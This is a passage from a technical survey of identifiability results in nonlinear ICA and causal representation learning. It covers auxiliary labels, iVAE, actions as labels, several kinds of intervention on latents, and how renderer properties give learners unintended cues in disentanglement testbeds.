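Normal latents also fail the condition if only their variances change, because the changes in ℓᵢ′ and ℓᵢ″ are then proportional. A second theorem covers such cases, provided that each latent's density belongs to an exponential family (a class that includes the normal distribution) and the label controls k of the density's parameters. Then nk + 1 suitable labels are enough to recover certain functions of the latents up to a linear mixture. For normal latents, these functions are z, z² or both, depending on what the label changes.

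| What the label changes in normal latents | Labels needed for five latents | What the learner can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Means only | 6 | A linear mixture of the latents |
| Variances only | 6 | Each latent, after linear ICA |
| Means and variances | 11 | Each latent |

Normal latents whose mean and variance both change meet Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner's own criterion for the first theorem, because the first and second derivatives of z, (1, 0), are never proportional to those of z², (2z, 2). They nevertheless remark that such latents are too simple for the theorem.

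### Labels in a variational autoencoder

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) replaced the variational autoencoder's fixed normal distribution of latents with one that depends on the label. In the resulting model, iVAE, the latents are independent given the label, and a network or lookup table maps the label to the parameters of each latent's distribution. The encoder also receives the label, and training is otherwise the same as for an ordinary variational autoencoder.

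The iVAE theory allows noisy observations and fewer latents than observed dimensions, while the contrastive framework assumes a noiseless mixing function and as many latents as observed dimensions. iVAE also has a decoder, so a designer can change one learned variable and inspect the resulting picture. The basic guarantee is again that certain functions of the latents can be recovered up to a linear mixture. Khemakhem and colleagues add that this mixture usually reduces to a reordering unless the label changes only the means.

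*On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) examines the contrastive framework with limited samples.

### When only some latents change

If the label changes m of the n latents, the other latents drop out of the equations in step 4, so 2m + 1 labels are enough to isolate each changing latent. In a similar extension of time-contrastive learning, the network has m features and recovers only the latents that vary between segments. In the lamp example, a learner restricted to one changing variable has to return the total light, because the light from both lamps changes with the environment. It can then recover the left lamp's share as the only remaining variable that is independent of the total.

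If two or more latents never change, guaranteeing their recovery, even as a block, requires an assumption beyond independence. As with two leftover latents in overlapping views, rotating them by an angle that depends on a changing latent can go unnoticed.

*Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (2023), by Kong and colleagues, uses this division into changing and invariant latents to transfer a classifier from several environments to a new one. In *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2025), Ng, Li and colleagues object that such work often assumes that the latents are independent or that the distribution of class labels doesn't change.

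Ng and colleagues instead allow the latents to depend on one another within an environment. Each pair of directly dependent latents adds an unknown to the equations, so the number of environments needed rises to 2n + 1 plus the number of such pairs. Five latents linked in a chain need 15 environments, and five that all depend directly on one another need 21. With a further condition on the class labels, and a learner that uses as few links as possible, they recover, as a block, the latents relevant to predicting the class. In pictures of horses, these might include the head and the saddle.

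### Recovering a few concepts from a large system

A designer may care about only a few of many latents. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, define a concept as a weighted sum of the latents, such as the redness of an object. They create each environment by filtering a base dataset for particular values of one or more concepts. The filter is noisy, and a picture's probability of passing falls along a bell curve of fixed width as its redness moves away from the chosen value.

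The base distribution can be arbitrary, so the latents don't have to be independent. Filtering multiplies the base density by one bell curve per chosen concept. The log ratio of the filtered density to the base density is therefore a quadratic function of the chosen concepts and doesn't involve the rest of the latent space, so the number of environments needed depends on the number of concepts, n, rather than the total number of latents.

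An iVAE-style proof would still need 2n + 1 environments for n concepts, because each concept has a linear and a quadratic coefficient to vary. Rajendran and colleagues reduce this to n + 2, including the base dataset, by using the fact that every filter has the same width. The filters must combine the concepts in sufficiently varied ways, and for any two concepts i and j, some environment must filter for i but not j. The method doesn't require knowing which concepts each environment filters for, and it recovers each concept's value up to scale and offset. For five concepts in a system with 1,000 latents, seven environments are typically enough, compared with roughly 1,000 for methods that recover every latent.

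In synthetic tests with two to four concepts and three to eight latents, R² ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 and MCC from 0.86 to 0.98. These tests used far fewer latents than the 1,000-latent example, so they don't test the advantage at that scale.

### Treating actions as labels

In a controlled environment, the action at each step can serve as the label. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) studies this for joint-embedding predictive architectures such as LeJEPA. These learners predict the representation of the next observation instead of its pixels.

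Each latent depends on some of the previous latents, the action and its own independent noise. The learner has an encoder and a transition model, which predicts a separate distribution for each learned variable. It minimises

−E[log p(ẑₜ | ẑₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)] − λH(ẑₜ),

where a is the action. The first term rewards accurate prediction, and the entropy H again discourages the encoder from discarding information. The encoder's outputs lie between 0 and 1.

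For d latents, the theorem gives componentwise recovery if the mixing function is smooth and invertible and there are 2d + 1 actions whose effects satisfy the variability condition. The proof holds the previous state fixed, compares actions and then follows the proof for labels. The latents can therefore influence one another over time, as long as they are independent given the previous state and the action.

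However, the theorem requires λ > 1, and its proof assumes that training reaches the objective's theoretical lower bound. When λ > 1, the learner can reach this bound only if its variables are spread uniformly over all combinations of values between 0 and 1, which makes them independent of one another at any single moment. Because each learned variable is a function of one planted latent, the planted latents must also be independent at any single moment, which is usually not true of latents that influence one another over time. The same proof works without this restriction when λ = 1.

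The experiments fit this reading. The practical loss gives weight α to prediction and 1 − α to an approximation of the entropy term, so λ is roughly (1 − α)/α. MCC was low when α was below 0.50 (λ above 1) and peaked at 0.948 near α = 0.51.

With five latents, the theorem asks for 11 actions. MCC was 0.857 with five actions and 0.959 with fifty, and the gains gradually levelled off. So recovery can be fairly good below the threshold, and having enough actions doesn't make it perfect. Liu and colleagues also broke the assumptions one at a time:

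- Removing more and more of the observed coordinates, so that the picture no longer determined the latents, reduced MCC from 0.958 to 0.531.
- Letting actions change only the means or only the variances of the transitions made recovery worse.
- Replacing the normal noise with Laplace or Student-t noise made little difference, but uniform noise did more damage.

The actions may not be the only reason for the good scores. Each latent's noise had its own action coordinate, so the variation was much more targeted than the theorem requires. The transition model also allowed influences between different latents in only one order, and such a restriction can itself help to separate latents.

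In four visual control environments, the method had a higher MCC than two similar learners without this guarantee. In one, a competing learner scored an R² of 0.989 with a nonlinear decoder but an MCC of only 0.485, so it had kept nearly all the information about the state but mixed the state variables together.

### Recovering the effects of actions

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, want to recover the effects of actions as well as the latents, but only up to a rotation or reflection. The latents are standard normal and follow

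zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Baₜ + noise,

where A and B are fixed matrices and the noise is normal. The learner minimises the squared error of its predictions while keeping its representation standard normal. The theorem has two main conditions.

The first concerns the predictable part of the next state, Azₜ + Baₜ. The smallest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix must exceed the square of the largest. Otherwise the encoder might replace one latent with a nonlinear function of another, as LeJEPA can when latents change at very different speeds.

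The second condition is that the action still varies in every direction once the state is known. Suppose a single latent follows z′ = 0.5z + 0.4a + noise, and the agent always chooses a = z. The data then follow z′ = 0.9z + noise, and a model in which the action has no effect fits them perfectly. If the agent instead chooses a = 0 when z = 1, the true average of the next state is 0.5, but the model predicts 0.9.

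The theorem holds with only a little randomness in the actions, but errors can still be large. If the random part of the action has variance σ², some predictors have an error 1/σ² times as large on a broad range of actions as on the training data. With σ = 0.1, an excess error of 0.001 in training can become 0.1. In the experiments, learners trained on actions fully determined by the state predicted well for those actions and poorly for others. Adding randomness improved both the predictions and the plans based on them. At least part of each action in a testbed should therefore be random.

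The rotation remains because these actions shift only the mean of the next state, and the learner's predictor can mix its variables freely. Liu and colleagues remove it by requiring richer changes and by modelling each variable's transition separately. Zhang and colleagues don't remove it, but they also don't need each latent to have its own independent noise.

### Labels that don't help

A label that doesn't change the latents gives the learner only ordinary samples, and one that changes them all in the same way may be no more useful, as with the variances (4, 4). For normal latents, the designer can check for this before training by building a matrix with one row per label. Each row lists every latent's mean divided by its variance, and 1 divided by its variance. After the designer subtracts a reference label's row from the others, the matrix should have rank 2n, where n is the number of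 latents. With two latents whose variances are always equal, the rank is at most 3, however many labels there are.

Labels calculated from the picture don't help either. Suppose an observed value is x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and the designer uses x₁ as the label. Once x₁ is known, z₁ determines z₂, so the latents are not independent given the label. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner point out that success with such labels would contradict Darmois's result, because the learner could calculate them from ordinary samples.

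The effect of wrong labels depends on which latents change. Suppose 10% of the pictures in each of two equally large environments carry the other environment's label. If the two latents have variances of (1, 1) in one environment and (4, 1) in the other, the position's variance under the two labels becomes 1.3 and 3.7 instead of 1 and 4. The difference is smaller, but the planted latents are still independent under each label. If the variances are (1, 1) and (4, 9), both latents tend to be unusually large or unusually small in magnitude in the mislabelled pictures, so their squares have a covariance of 2.16 under each label. The planted latents then violate the learner's assumption of independence under each label, and a different set of variables may fit better. More data with the same errors won't fix this. Chen and colleagues tested wrong labels on rendered scenes in *CausalVerse*, where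 label errors are one of several possible causes of failed recovery.

An intervention is a kind of environment in which an outside change affects how particular latents are generated. The learner can then use the pattern of which latents changed, even when the latents cause one another.

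## Using interventions on the latent variables

Suppose again that a lamp lights the right side of the scene, but now the disc's position affects its brightness in the same picture. The position z₁ is standard normal, and the brightness is

z₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6ε,

where ε is independent standard normal noise. With ordinary samples, a learner could replace z₂ with ε, which measures how bright the disc is for its position. Together, z₁ and ε determine the picture just as well as z₁ and z₂ do. They are also independent, so this model has no causal link at all. Pictures made after someone has changed the rule for z₁ or z₂ can rule it out, but only if the change is of the right kind.

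### Kinds of intervention

An intervention changes the rule for one latent, called the target. The rules for all other latents stay the same, but the target's effects can still change because they depend on its value. The table shows four interventions on the disc's brightness.

| Intervention | New rule for brightness | Influence of position |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-value | z₂ = 1 | Removed |
| Perfect | z₂ = a new random draw | Removed |
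| Soft | z₂ = 0.4z₁ + 0.6ε | Weakened |
| Soft, noise only | z₂ = 0.8z₁ + 1.2ε | Unchanged |

In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) call fixed-value interventions "do-interventions" and count both these and perfect interventions as special cases of soft ones. Below, "soft" refers only to interventions that leave some influence of the target's causes in place.

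An intervention can have one target or several. If the targets are unknown, the learner knows only which dataset each picture belongs to.

The data can also be paired or unpaired. Unpaired data have one set of pictures made under the normal rules and another set for each intervention, with no scene in common. Paired data show the same scene before and after an intervention, with the same noise for every latent that wasn't a target. A simulator can produce such pairs by reusing its random numbers, but they are hard to get in a biology experiment. Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, point out that the learner usually doesn't know which pairs underwent the same intervention, whereas unpaired datasets are already grouped by intervention.

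### Fixing a latent at one value

Suppose the designer makes a dataset in which the disc's position is always 1. Every function of z₁ alone is constant in this dataset, while a mixture such as z₁ + z₂ still varies, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The learner can therefore look for a variable that stays constant. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, proved that this works if the mixing function is a polynomial and the learner's decoder is a polynomial of the same degree. The proof has two steps:

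1. The learned variables must be linear mixtures of the planted latents. Take a single latent and polynomials of degree 2. The decoder contains both ẑ and ẑ², and to reproduce the observations both must have degree 2 or less in z. If ẑ contained z², then ẑ² would contain z⁴. So ẑ is linear in z.
2. A learned variable that is constant in the dataset equals a multiple of the fixed latent, plus a weighted sum of the other latents, plus a constant. The weighted sum must then be constant too. The other latents vary in every direction, so all their weights are zero.

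One fixed-value dataset per latent, together with ordinary samples, is therefore enough to recover every latent up to order, scale and offset. The theorem allows any causal graph and almost any distribution of the latents. It also holds if the designer selects ordinary pictures with a certain background colour instead of intervening to set the colour, so a learner that succeeds hasn't necessarily used anything causal.

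In simulations with six or ten latents and polynomial mixing, one fixed value per latent gave an MCC of at least 0.95. On rendered pictures of two balls, where the mixing function isn't a polynomial, the MCC was only 0.33–0.43. It rose to 0.65–0.74 with three fixed values per latent and to 0.81–0.88 with nine.

*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) shows that fixed-value interventions don't guarantee even linear recovery when the mixing function can be any smooth invertible map. Each dataset covers only a thin slice of the latent space, such as z₁ = 1, so the learner can scramble the latents inside a small region that no slice touches, without changing their density. The scrambled latents then fit every dataset. Adding more fixed values leaves less room for this scrambling.

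Polynomial mixing can also make interventions unnecessary. Ahuja and colleagues prove that ordinary samples are enough if each latent has a bounded range that doesn't depend on the values of the others, even if the latents are correlated within those ranges. With independent uniform latents and no interventions, a learner that used this property had an MCC of 0.91 to 0.99. A designer who wants to test interventions under polynomial mixing should therefore avoid latents with such ranges.

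### Randomising one latent at a time

A perfect intervention on brightness breaks its correlation with position, which helps rule out the model that replaced z₂ with ε. That model's encoder computes (z₂ − 0.8z₁)/0.6, which is independent of position in ordinary samples. If the designer instead draws z₂ from a standard normal distribution regardless of position, the encoder's output has a correlation of −0.62 with position. Under that model, the intervention would have created a causal link, but perfect interventions only remove links.

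An intervention on position alone would not have exposed the error, because it changes the distribution of z₁ but leaves z₁ and ε independent. Squires and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that failing to intervene on even one latent can make the whole model ambiguous. They prove that d latents require d interventions in the worst case, whereas d − 1 would be enough if the latents were observed directly.

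They also prove that one perfect intervention per latent, together with ordinary samples, is enough if the mixing function is linear, each latent is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and the causal graph has no loops. The learner doesn't need to know the targets or which dataset is the ordinary one. The version of the proof below takes the ordinary dataset as known and replaces their matrix factorisation with an equivalent regression.

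Let eᵢ be the noise in latent i divided by its standard deviation. From the covariance matrix of a dataset, the learner can compute the sum e₁² + … + e_d² for any observation, although it can't yet see the separate terms. An intervention on latent i changes only the term eᵢ². For the disc, the sums are:

| Dataset | Sum of squares |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | z₁² + (z₂ − 0.8z₁)²/0.36 |
| Position redrawn with variance 4 | z₁²/4 + (z₂ − 0.8z₁)²/0.36 |
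| Brightness redrawn with variance 1 | z₁² + z₂² |

The proof then goes as follows:

1. Subtract the ordinary sum from the sum for each intervention. The difference involves only the target and its direct causes. It is −¾z₁² for position and z₂² − (z₂ − 0.8z₁)²/0.36 for brightness.
2. For a latent without causes, the difference is a multiple of a single square, so the learner can read off the latent up to scale. At least one such latent exists, because the graph has no loops.
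3. For any other latent, the difference depends on two quantities, the latent itself and the weighted sum of its causes. If the learner has already recovered all the causes, only one of these quantities is new. If a cause is missing, both are new. The learner can therefore tell which dataset to use next.
4. The new quantity is the target plus some unknown combination of latents already recovered, w = zᵢ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … . In the dataset where zᵢ was the target, zᵢ is independent of all those latents, because none of them is an effect of zᵢ. So w is uncorrelated with all of them only if every b is zero. Regressing w on the recovered latents and keeping the remainder therefore gives zᵢ up to scale.
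5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every latent is known. Then regress each latent on the ones recovered before it, using the ordinary samples. The latents with nonzero weights are its direct causes.

Step 4 fails with soft interventions. If the intervention only reduces the influence of position on brightness from 0.8 to 0.4, the variable uncorrelated with position is z₂ − 0.4z₁, and the learner returns that instead of z₂. The learner can still work out which latents are direct or indirect causes of which others. With a noise-only intervention, it can't do even that, because the difference is a multiple of the single square (z₂ − 0.8z₁)², so brightness looks like a latent without causes. Buchholz and colleagues show that if all the interventions are noise-only, any causal graph fits the data.

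Squires and colleagues tested their method on 500 random models with five latents at each sample size, and the errors shrank as the sample size grew from 2,500 to 250,000. When they took the model's parameters from a gene expression dataset, where the influences were weaker, they used between one million and 100 million simulated samples. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) extends the theorem to systems with more latents than observed variables and shows that one perfect intervention per latent is still enough.

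### When the mixing function is nonlinear

Buchholz and colleagues keep the linear latent model with Gaussian noise, but allow any smooth invertible mixing function. For Gaussian latents, the log ratio between the densities of two datasets is, up to a constant, a multiple of the difference between the sums of squares in their exponents. The mixing function cancels out of this ratio, as it did for labels. They use the shape of these differences to prove that the latents can be recovered up to a linear map, and the argument used for linear mixing then separates them. One perfect intervention per latent is again enough, and the targets can be unknown.

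Their learner is a classifier that tells ordinary samples from intervention samples and whose output layer has the form of the log ratio. In simulations with five or ten latents, its MCC was 0.93 to 0.99, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 for an ordinary variational autoencoder. On pictures of two, five and ten balls, its MCC was 0.87, 0.94 and 0.89. All these interventions shifted the target's mean. Without a shift, the theorem still holds, but training often failed to find the best solution. A testbed whose interventions change only variances may therefore produce failures unrelated to identifiability.

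von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, also drop the linear Gaussian model. Their theorem for any number of latents uses two different perfect interventions on each one. Suppose the designer makes two datasets that redraw brightness from two different distributions. Everything else is the same in both, so the density ratio between them depends on brightness alone. A ratio between an intervention dataset and ordinary samples would also depend on position, because position influences brightness in the ordinary samples.

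The learner's model must reproduce this ratio with one of its variables. If the ratio always rises or always falls with brightness, brightness must be a function of that variable alone. Two normal distributions with different means and the same variance meet this condition. This result doesn't require the ordinary samples, and recovery is componentwise.

For exactly two latents, one perfect intervention on each is enough, together with ordinary samples. A learner that attributed each intervention to the wrong latent could fit the data only if the original and new distributions happened to match in a special way, which the theorem excludes. In tests on 50 random two-latent models, the learner with the correct graph and targets usually fitted best, and only that learner had an MCC close to 1. A learner that was told the causal order also approximately recovered three latents from one intervention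 each, so two interventions per latent may be more than a learner needs in practice.

The title's "unknown interventions" needs some qualification, because the learner must know which two datasets share a target. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, point out that knowing this is the same as knowing the targets when each intervention acts on one latent. The learner can call the shared target of one pair "latent 1", that of another pair "latent 2", and so on. Their comparison of earlier results lists a 2024 theorem by Varici and colleagues that does not require knowing which datasets share a target.

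If only the graph is needed, less information may be enough. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) gives conditions for recovering the graph from at most one unknown intervention per latent variable, without assuming linearity or Gaussian noise.

### Soft interventions and several targets at once

Real interventions often affect several latents and rarely remove all of the influence of those latents' causes. Bing, Ninad and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions*, prove that linearly mixed latents can be recovered from datasets in which several latents are fixed at once. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions*, also assume linear mixing, and study both perfect and soft interventions whose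 sets of targets are unknown. Zhang, Greenewald and colleagues (2023) used soft interventions on one latent at a time with polynomial mixing, and could recover each latent only up to mixing with its direct and indirect causes.

Ng and colleagues allow soft interventions, unknown sets of targets and any smooth invertible mixing function at once. Each latent is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and both the function and the noise can change between datasets. The learner recovers the full causal graph, but some latents may stay mixed with some of their direct causes.

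Suppose position affects brightness, and brightness affects the camera's exposure time. The learner could replace exposure with exposure plus any function of brightness. The result is still a latent caused by brightness, so soft interventions can't reveal the replacement. If the learner added position to brightness in the same way, exposure would also seem to depend on position, because the learner would need to subtract position again to predict exposure. A learner that penalizes extra links therefore rejects this second replacement. In general, a latent can stay mixed only with direct causes that also directly cause all its effects.

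By the formula of Ng and colleagues, this chain of three latents needs at least 14 datasets, whereas the theorem by Buchholz and colleagues would need four, including the ordinary one. A designer who wants to compare the two theorems has to build two latent models, because they can't both apply to the same chain. Buchholz and colleagues require linear influences between latents, while Ng and colleagues need at least some nonlinear ones, because their proof uses third derivatives of the log-density, which vanish in a linear Gaussian model.

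The table summarises the results for unpaired data. The rows for Zhang and colleagues and for Varici and colleagues are based on the comparison by Ng and colleagues, which lists the type of intervention but not how many are needed.

| Result | Mixing function | Latent model | Interventions | What the learner recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Any graph | One fixed value per latent | Each latent, up to scale and offset |
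| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect per latent | Each latent, up to scale |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One soft per latent, not noise-only | Which latents are direct or indirect causes of which |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Smooth, invertible | Linear, Gaussian | One perfect per latent | Each latent, up to scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Smooth, invertible | Two latents, no special form | One perfect per latent | Each latent, possibly stretched |
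| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Smooth, invertible | No special form | Two perfect per latent, in known pairs | Each latent, possibly stretched |
| Zhang and colleagues | Polynomial | Nonlinear | Soft, one target at a time | Each latent, mixed with its direct and indirect causes |
| Varici and colleagues | Linear | Additive noise | Perfect, several targets | Each latent |
| Varici and colleagues | Linear | No special form | Soft, several targets | Each latent, mixed with its direct and indirect causes |
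| Ng and colleagues | Smooth, invertible | Nonlinear, additive Gaussian noise | Many soft, several targets | Each latent, possibly mixed with some direct causes |

### Pairs before and after an intervention

Pairs reduce the need for assumptions about the latent model. In the disc example, redrawing the position also changes the brightness, because the lamp lights the disc differently there, but redrawing the brightness does not change the position. Position is therefore the only latent that ever stays fixed while another changes, so the learner can isolate it as it would isolate content.

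Brightness changes in every one of these pairs, so the learner has to isolate it another way. When the designer redraws brightness, its new value is independent of everything in the earlier picture. If the learner added some function of position to brightness, the result would depend on the earlier picture, because position hasn't changed. The learner can therefore use independence to isolate brightness too.

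Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proved the general result. As Li and colleagues summarise it, the learner recovers each latent componentwise, along with the causal graph, from pairs of observations made before and after unknown perfect interventions. The learner must know the number of latents, and each latent must sometimes be the only target of an intervention.

### Interventions over time

In CITRIS (Lippe et al., 2022), a method for sequences, the learner receives a record of which latents were intervened on at each step. Suppose someone sometimes resets the disc's position and sometimes its brightness. The rule for each latent's next value then depends on whether that latent was reset, whereas the rule for a mixture of the two would depend on both resets. The learner can use this difference to separate position from brightness, as long as the two resets don't always happen together.

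BISCUIT, a 2023 method by the same group, doesn't need known targets. It uses an observed action, such as the movement of a robot arm, and assumes that the action either affects a given latent or doesn't. Each latent then follows one of two rules at each step. A mixture of position and brightness could follow up to four, because an action might affect neither, both or either one alone. Allowing only two rules per variable can therefore exclude the mixture. If every action affects both latents or neither, the mixture also has only two rules, so this limit can't separate position from brightness.

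### Coarse interventions and levels of abstraction

Often no available intervention can change one latent alone. Li and colleagues study what a learner can recover from pairs when the interventions act on arbitrary sets of latents. They group latents into one block if exactly the same interventions leave them unchanged. The learner recovers a simplified causal graph whose nodes are the blocks.

Take a disc with a position, a brightness and a size. One intervention always redraws position and brightness together, and another redraws size. The blocks depend on the causal links between size and the other two latents:

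| Causal link | Unmoved when position and brightness are redrawn | Unmoved when size is redrawn | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None with size | Size | Position, brightness | Position and brightness together; size |
| Position affects size | Nothing | Position, brightness | Position and brightness together; size |
| Size affects brightness | Size | Position | Position; brightness; size |

When size affects brightness, the learner can separate all three latents, even though no intervention targets position or brightness alone. Position is the only latent that stays fixed when size changes, and size is the only one that stays fixed when the other two change. If the designer redraws position and brightness independently of each other, and the learner assumes this, the learner can then use that independence to isolate brightness.

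If neither position nor brightness is linked to size, the two always move together, and the learner may well choose the wrong variables. Suppose position and brightness have the correlation of 0.8 from the lamp example, and the intervention redraws them as independent standard normals. Their sum and difference, divided by √2, are then independent both before and after the intervention, so the learner can explain the data with these two variables and no causal link between them. The planted latents need a link from position to brightness, so a preference for simple graphs favours the sum and difference.

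The theorem as stated is too strong, because the rule fails in some cases. Suppose the only intervention redraws position, which affects brightness, while size is unrelated to both. The rule puts position and brightness in one block and size in another, with no link between the blocks. But the learner could replace brightness with brightness plus size. This variable behaves like a latent that both position and size influence, and it fits every pair. The learner's first block would then contain information about size, and its graph would have a link that the designer didn't plant. The rule is safer for groups of latents that stay fixed together, such as position and brightness in the first two rows of the table.

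The level of abstraction a learner recovers can depend on the interventions the designer provides. If several learners trained on coarse interventions all return position and brightness as one block, their agreement is weak evidence that the block is a natural abstraction, because the interventions never changed one without the other. The designer can check by adding interventions that resample position and brightness separately, while keeping the renderer and the rules for ordinary scenes the same. If the learners then split the block, the original interventions had set the level of abstraction.

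## Finding and removing unintended cues

A learner may recover planted latents from cues the designer did not intend, such as the way the renderer turns latents into pixels. Several such cues are common in standard test environments, so an MCC of 0.95 after planting sparse transitions does not show that the learner used the transitions.

### Success that depends on the random seed

In 2019, Locatello and colleagues tested how well six kinds of variational autoencoder (VAE) separate latents when trained only on single images. They used seven datasets, six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting, all with the same network architecture. Some models separated the latents well, but on average the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

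Good settings didn't transfer well to other datasets and metrics. The setting that scored best with one seed did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed. This fell to 59.3% on a randomly chosen dataset, and to 54.9% when the metric changed too. Quantities that don't require the true latents, such as reconstruction error, gave no reliable guidance for choosing settings.

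The successes are consistent with the impossibility theorem, which leaves open which of the equally good solutions training will reach. Locatello and colleagues conclude that the model must be biased towards certain solutions, and that these must match the dataset's true latents. The seed strongly affects the results, which suggests that training can reach several different solutions, so a designer should report scores across many seeds and not just the best run.

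### Why variational autoencoders favour certain axes

A VAE usually assumes that its latent variables follow a standard normal distribution, which rotation leaves unchanged. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traced the VAE's preference for particular axes to a simplification in the encoder. For each picture, the encoder adds random noise to each latent variable, usually independently of the noise in the others.

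Suppose a small step in the disc's position changes the pixels three times as much as an equal step in its brightness, and the two changes are at right angles in pixel space. If the encoder adds noise with variances s₁ and s₂, the average squared pixel error is proportional to 9s₁ + s₂. The training penalty discourages precise encoding and roughly fixes the product s₁s₂ at some value s². The lowest possible error is then 6s, with less noise in position than in brightness. For the rotated variables u₁ and u₂, each step changes the pixels by a squared distance of (9 + 1)/2 = 5, so the lowest error is 10s. The VAE therefore favours the planted axes, because they allow it to encode position, which affects the pixels more, with greater precision than brightness.

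This effect generally favours axes that change the pixels in directions at right angles to each other. These are the local principal directions, which principal component analysis (PCA) would find among very similar pictures. They match the planted latents only if the renderer happens to align the latents' effects on the pixels with these directions. If position and brightness changed the pixels equally strongly, the lowest error would be the same at every angle and the preference would disappear.

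To test whether independent noise in the encoder causes disentanglement, Rolínek and colleagues allowed the noise to be correlated. On dSprites, the average disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder. *Disentangling Disentanglement* (2024) also attributes the effect to independent noise.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) argues that latents are identifiable if they are independent and their effects on the pixels are at right angles. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which the paper claims to challenge, because the theorem allows any mixing function and the right-angle condition restricts it. The two conditions also fail to identify normally distributed latents that all change the pixels equally strongly, because any rotation of those latents keeps them independent and their effects at right angles.

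### Small image changes that remove the preference

Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, showed how much of the VAEs' success depends on this alignment. They altered the images slightly but kept the latents the same:

1. Train a β-VAE, a VAE with an adjustable penalty, several times. Keep the runs that separated the latents best and worst.
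2. Train a network to make small changes to the images, so that they become easier to reconstruct from the worst run's variables and harder to reconstruct from the best run's.
3. Apply the changes to the whole dataset and train new models on it.

The table shows the mutual information gap on Shapes3D, a dataset of rendered objects in a room. For each latent, the gap is the difference between how much information the best and second-best learned variables contain about it, as a share of the latent's entropy. The last column is a control with random pixel noise of the same maximum size.

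| Learner | Original images | Altered images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Permutation-contrastive learning | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

SlowVAE's score fell by three quarters, even though its theorem relies on sparse steps over time and allows any smooth invertible renderer. So most of its success on the original images depended on the renderer. Permutation-contrastive learning, which isn't a VAE, was unaffected. The dSprites results are harder to interpret because random noise alone lowered several scores there and hurt FactorVAE more than the designed changes did.

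### Renderers that preserve distances

A renderer also provides an unintended cue if it is a local isometry, meaning that equal small steps in the latents change the pixels by equal distances, whatever the direction and starting point. *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) proves that unordered single images are then enough to recover latents that are independent and sufficiently non-Gaussian. The method first recovers the latents up to a linear mixture using Hessian eigenmaps, which fit flat patches to groups of similar images and join the patches. Linear ICA then separates the latents.

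Very simple testbeds can meet both conditions. In one, a white square moves around a black background, with coordinates drawn from uniform distributions. Horan and colleagues also used an image generator to make eight sets of realistic pictures, each with two uniformly distributed latents, such as a cat's pose and fur colour. Their method recovered the latents in all eight, while ordinary autoencoders did no better than PCA. On the cat pictures, their method's MCC was 0.97, compared with 0.39 for one of the autoencoders.

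The condition doesn't have to hold exactly. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* shows that a renderer close to a local isometry still allows linear recovery with small errors, and that ICA can tolerate a small nonlinear disturbance.

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar condition to the trained network. If the layers after a certain point nearly preserve small distances, and retraining always gives the network the same outputs, then the variables at that point are nearly the same in every training run, up to a rotation, reflection or shift. The error bound is proportional to √(2L + L²), where L is 0 if the layers preserve distances exactly. This factor is already 0.14 when L is 0.01, and 0.46 when L is 0.1. Linear ICA can remove the remaining rotation if the variables are non-Gaussian.

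This result concerns agreement between training runs. Matching the true latents requires a similar condition on the renderer. Nelson and colleagues found that an ordinary autoencoder followed by linear ICA separated the latents on several benchmarks about as well as some of the best existing methods. This combination is a useful baseline for a testbed, because if it scores as high on single images as a learner that uses the planted structure, the structure wasn't needed.

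The ICA step fails when the latents are normal, but a distance-preserving renderer still allows linear recovery from single images. A test of whether LeJEPA recovers normal latents linearly can therefore succeed because of the renderer rather than LeJEPA.

### Renderers built from separate parts

Many testbeds draw several objects on a plain background. If the background is black and the objects never overlap, the picture is the sum of one picture per object, so the effect of moving one object doesn't depend on where the others are. If z₁ and z₂ belong to different objects, the mixed second derivative of every pixel with respect to z₁ and z₂ is therefore zero. If z₁ and z₂ are rotated by 45 degrees, the mixed derivative with respect to the rotated variables is half the difference between the pixel's second derivatives with respect to z₁ and z₂, which is usually not zero. A learner whose decoder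 adds up separate pictures can therefore separate the objects, though not necessarily the latents of one object.

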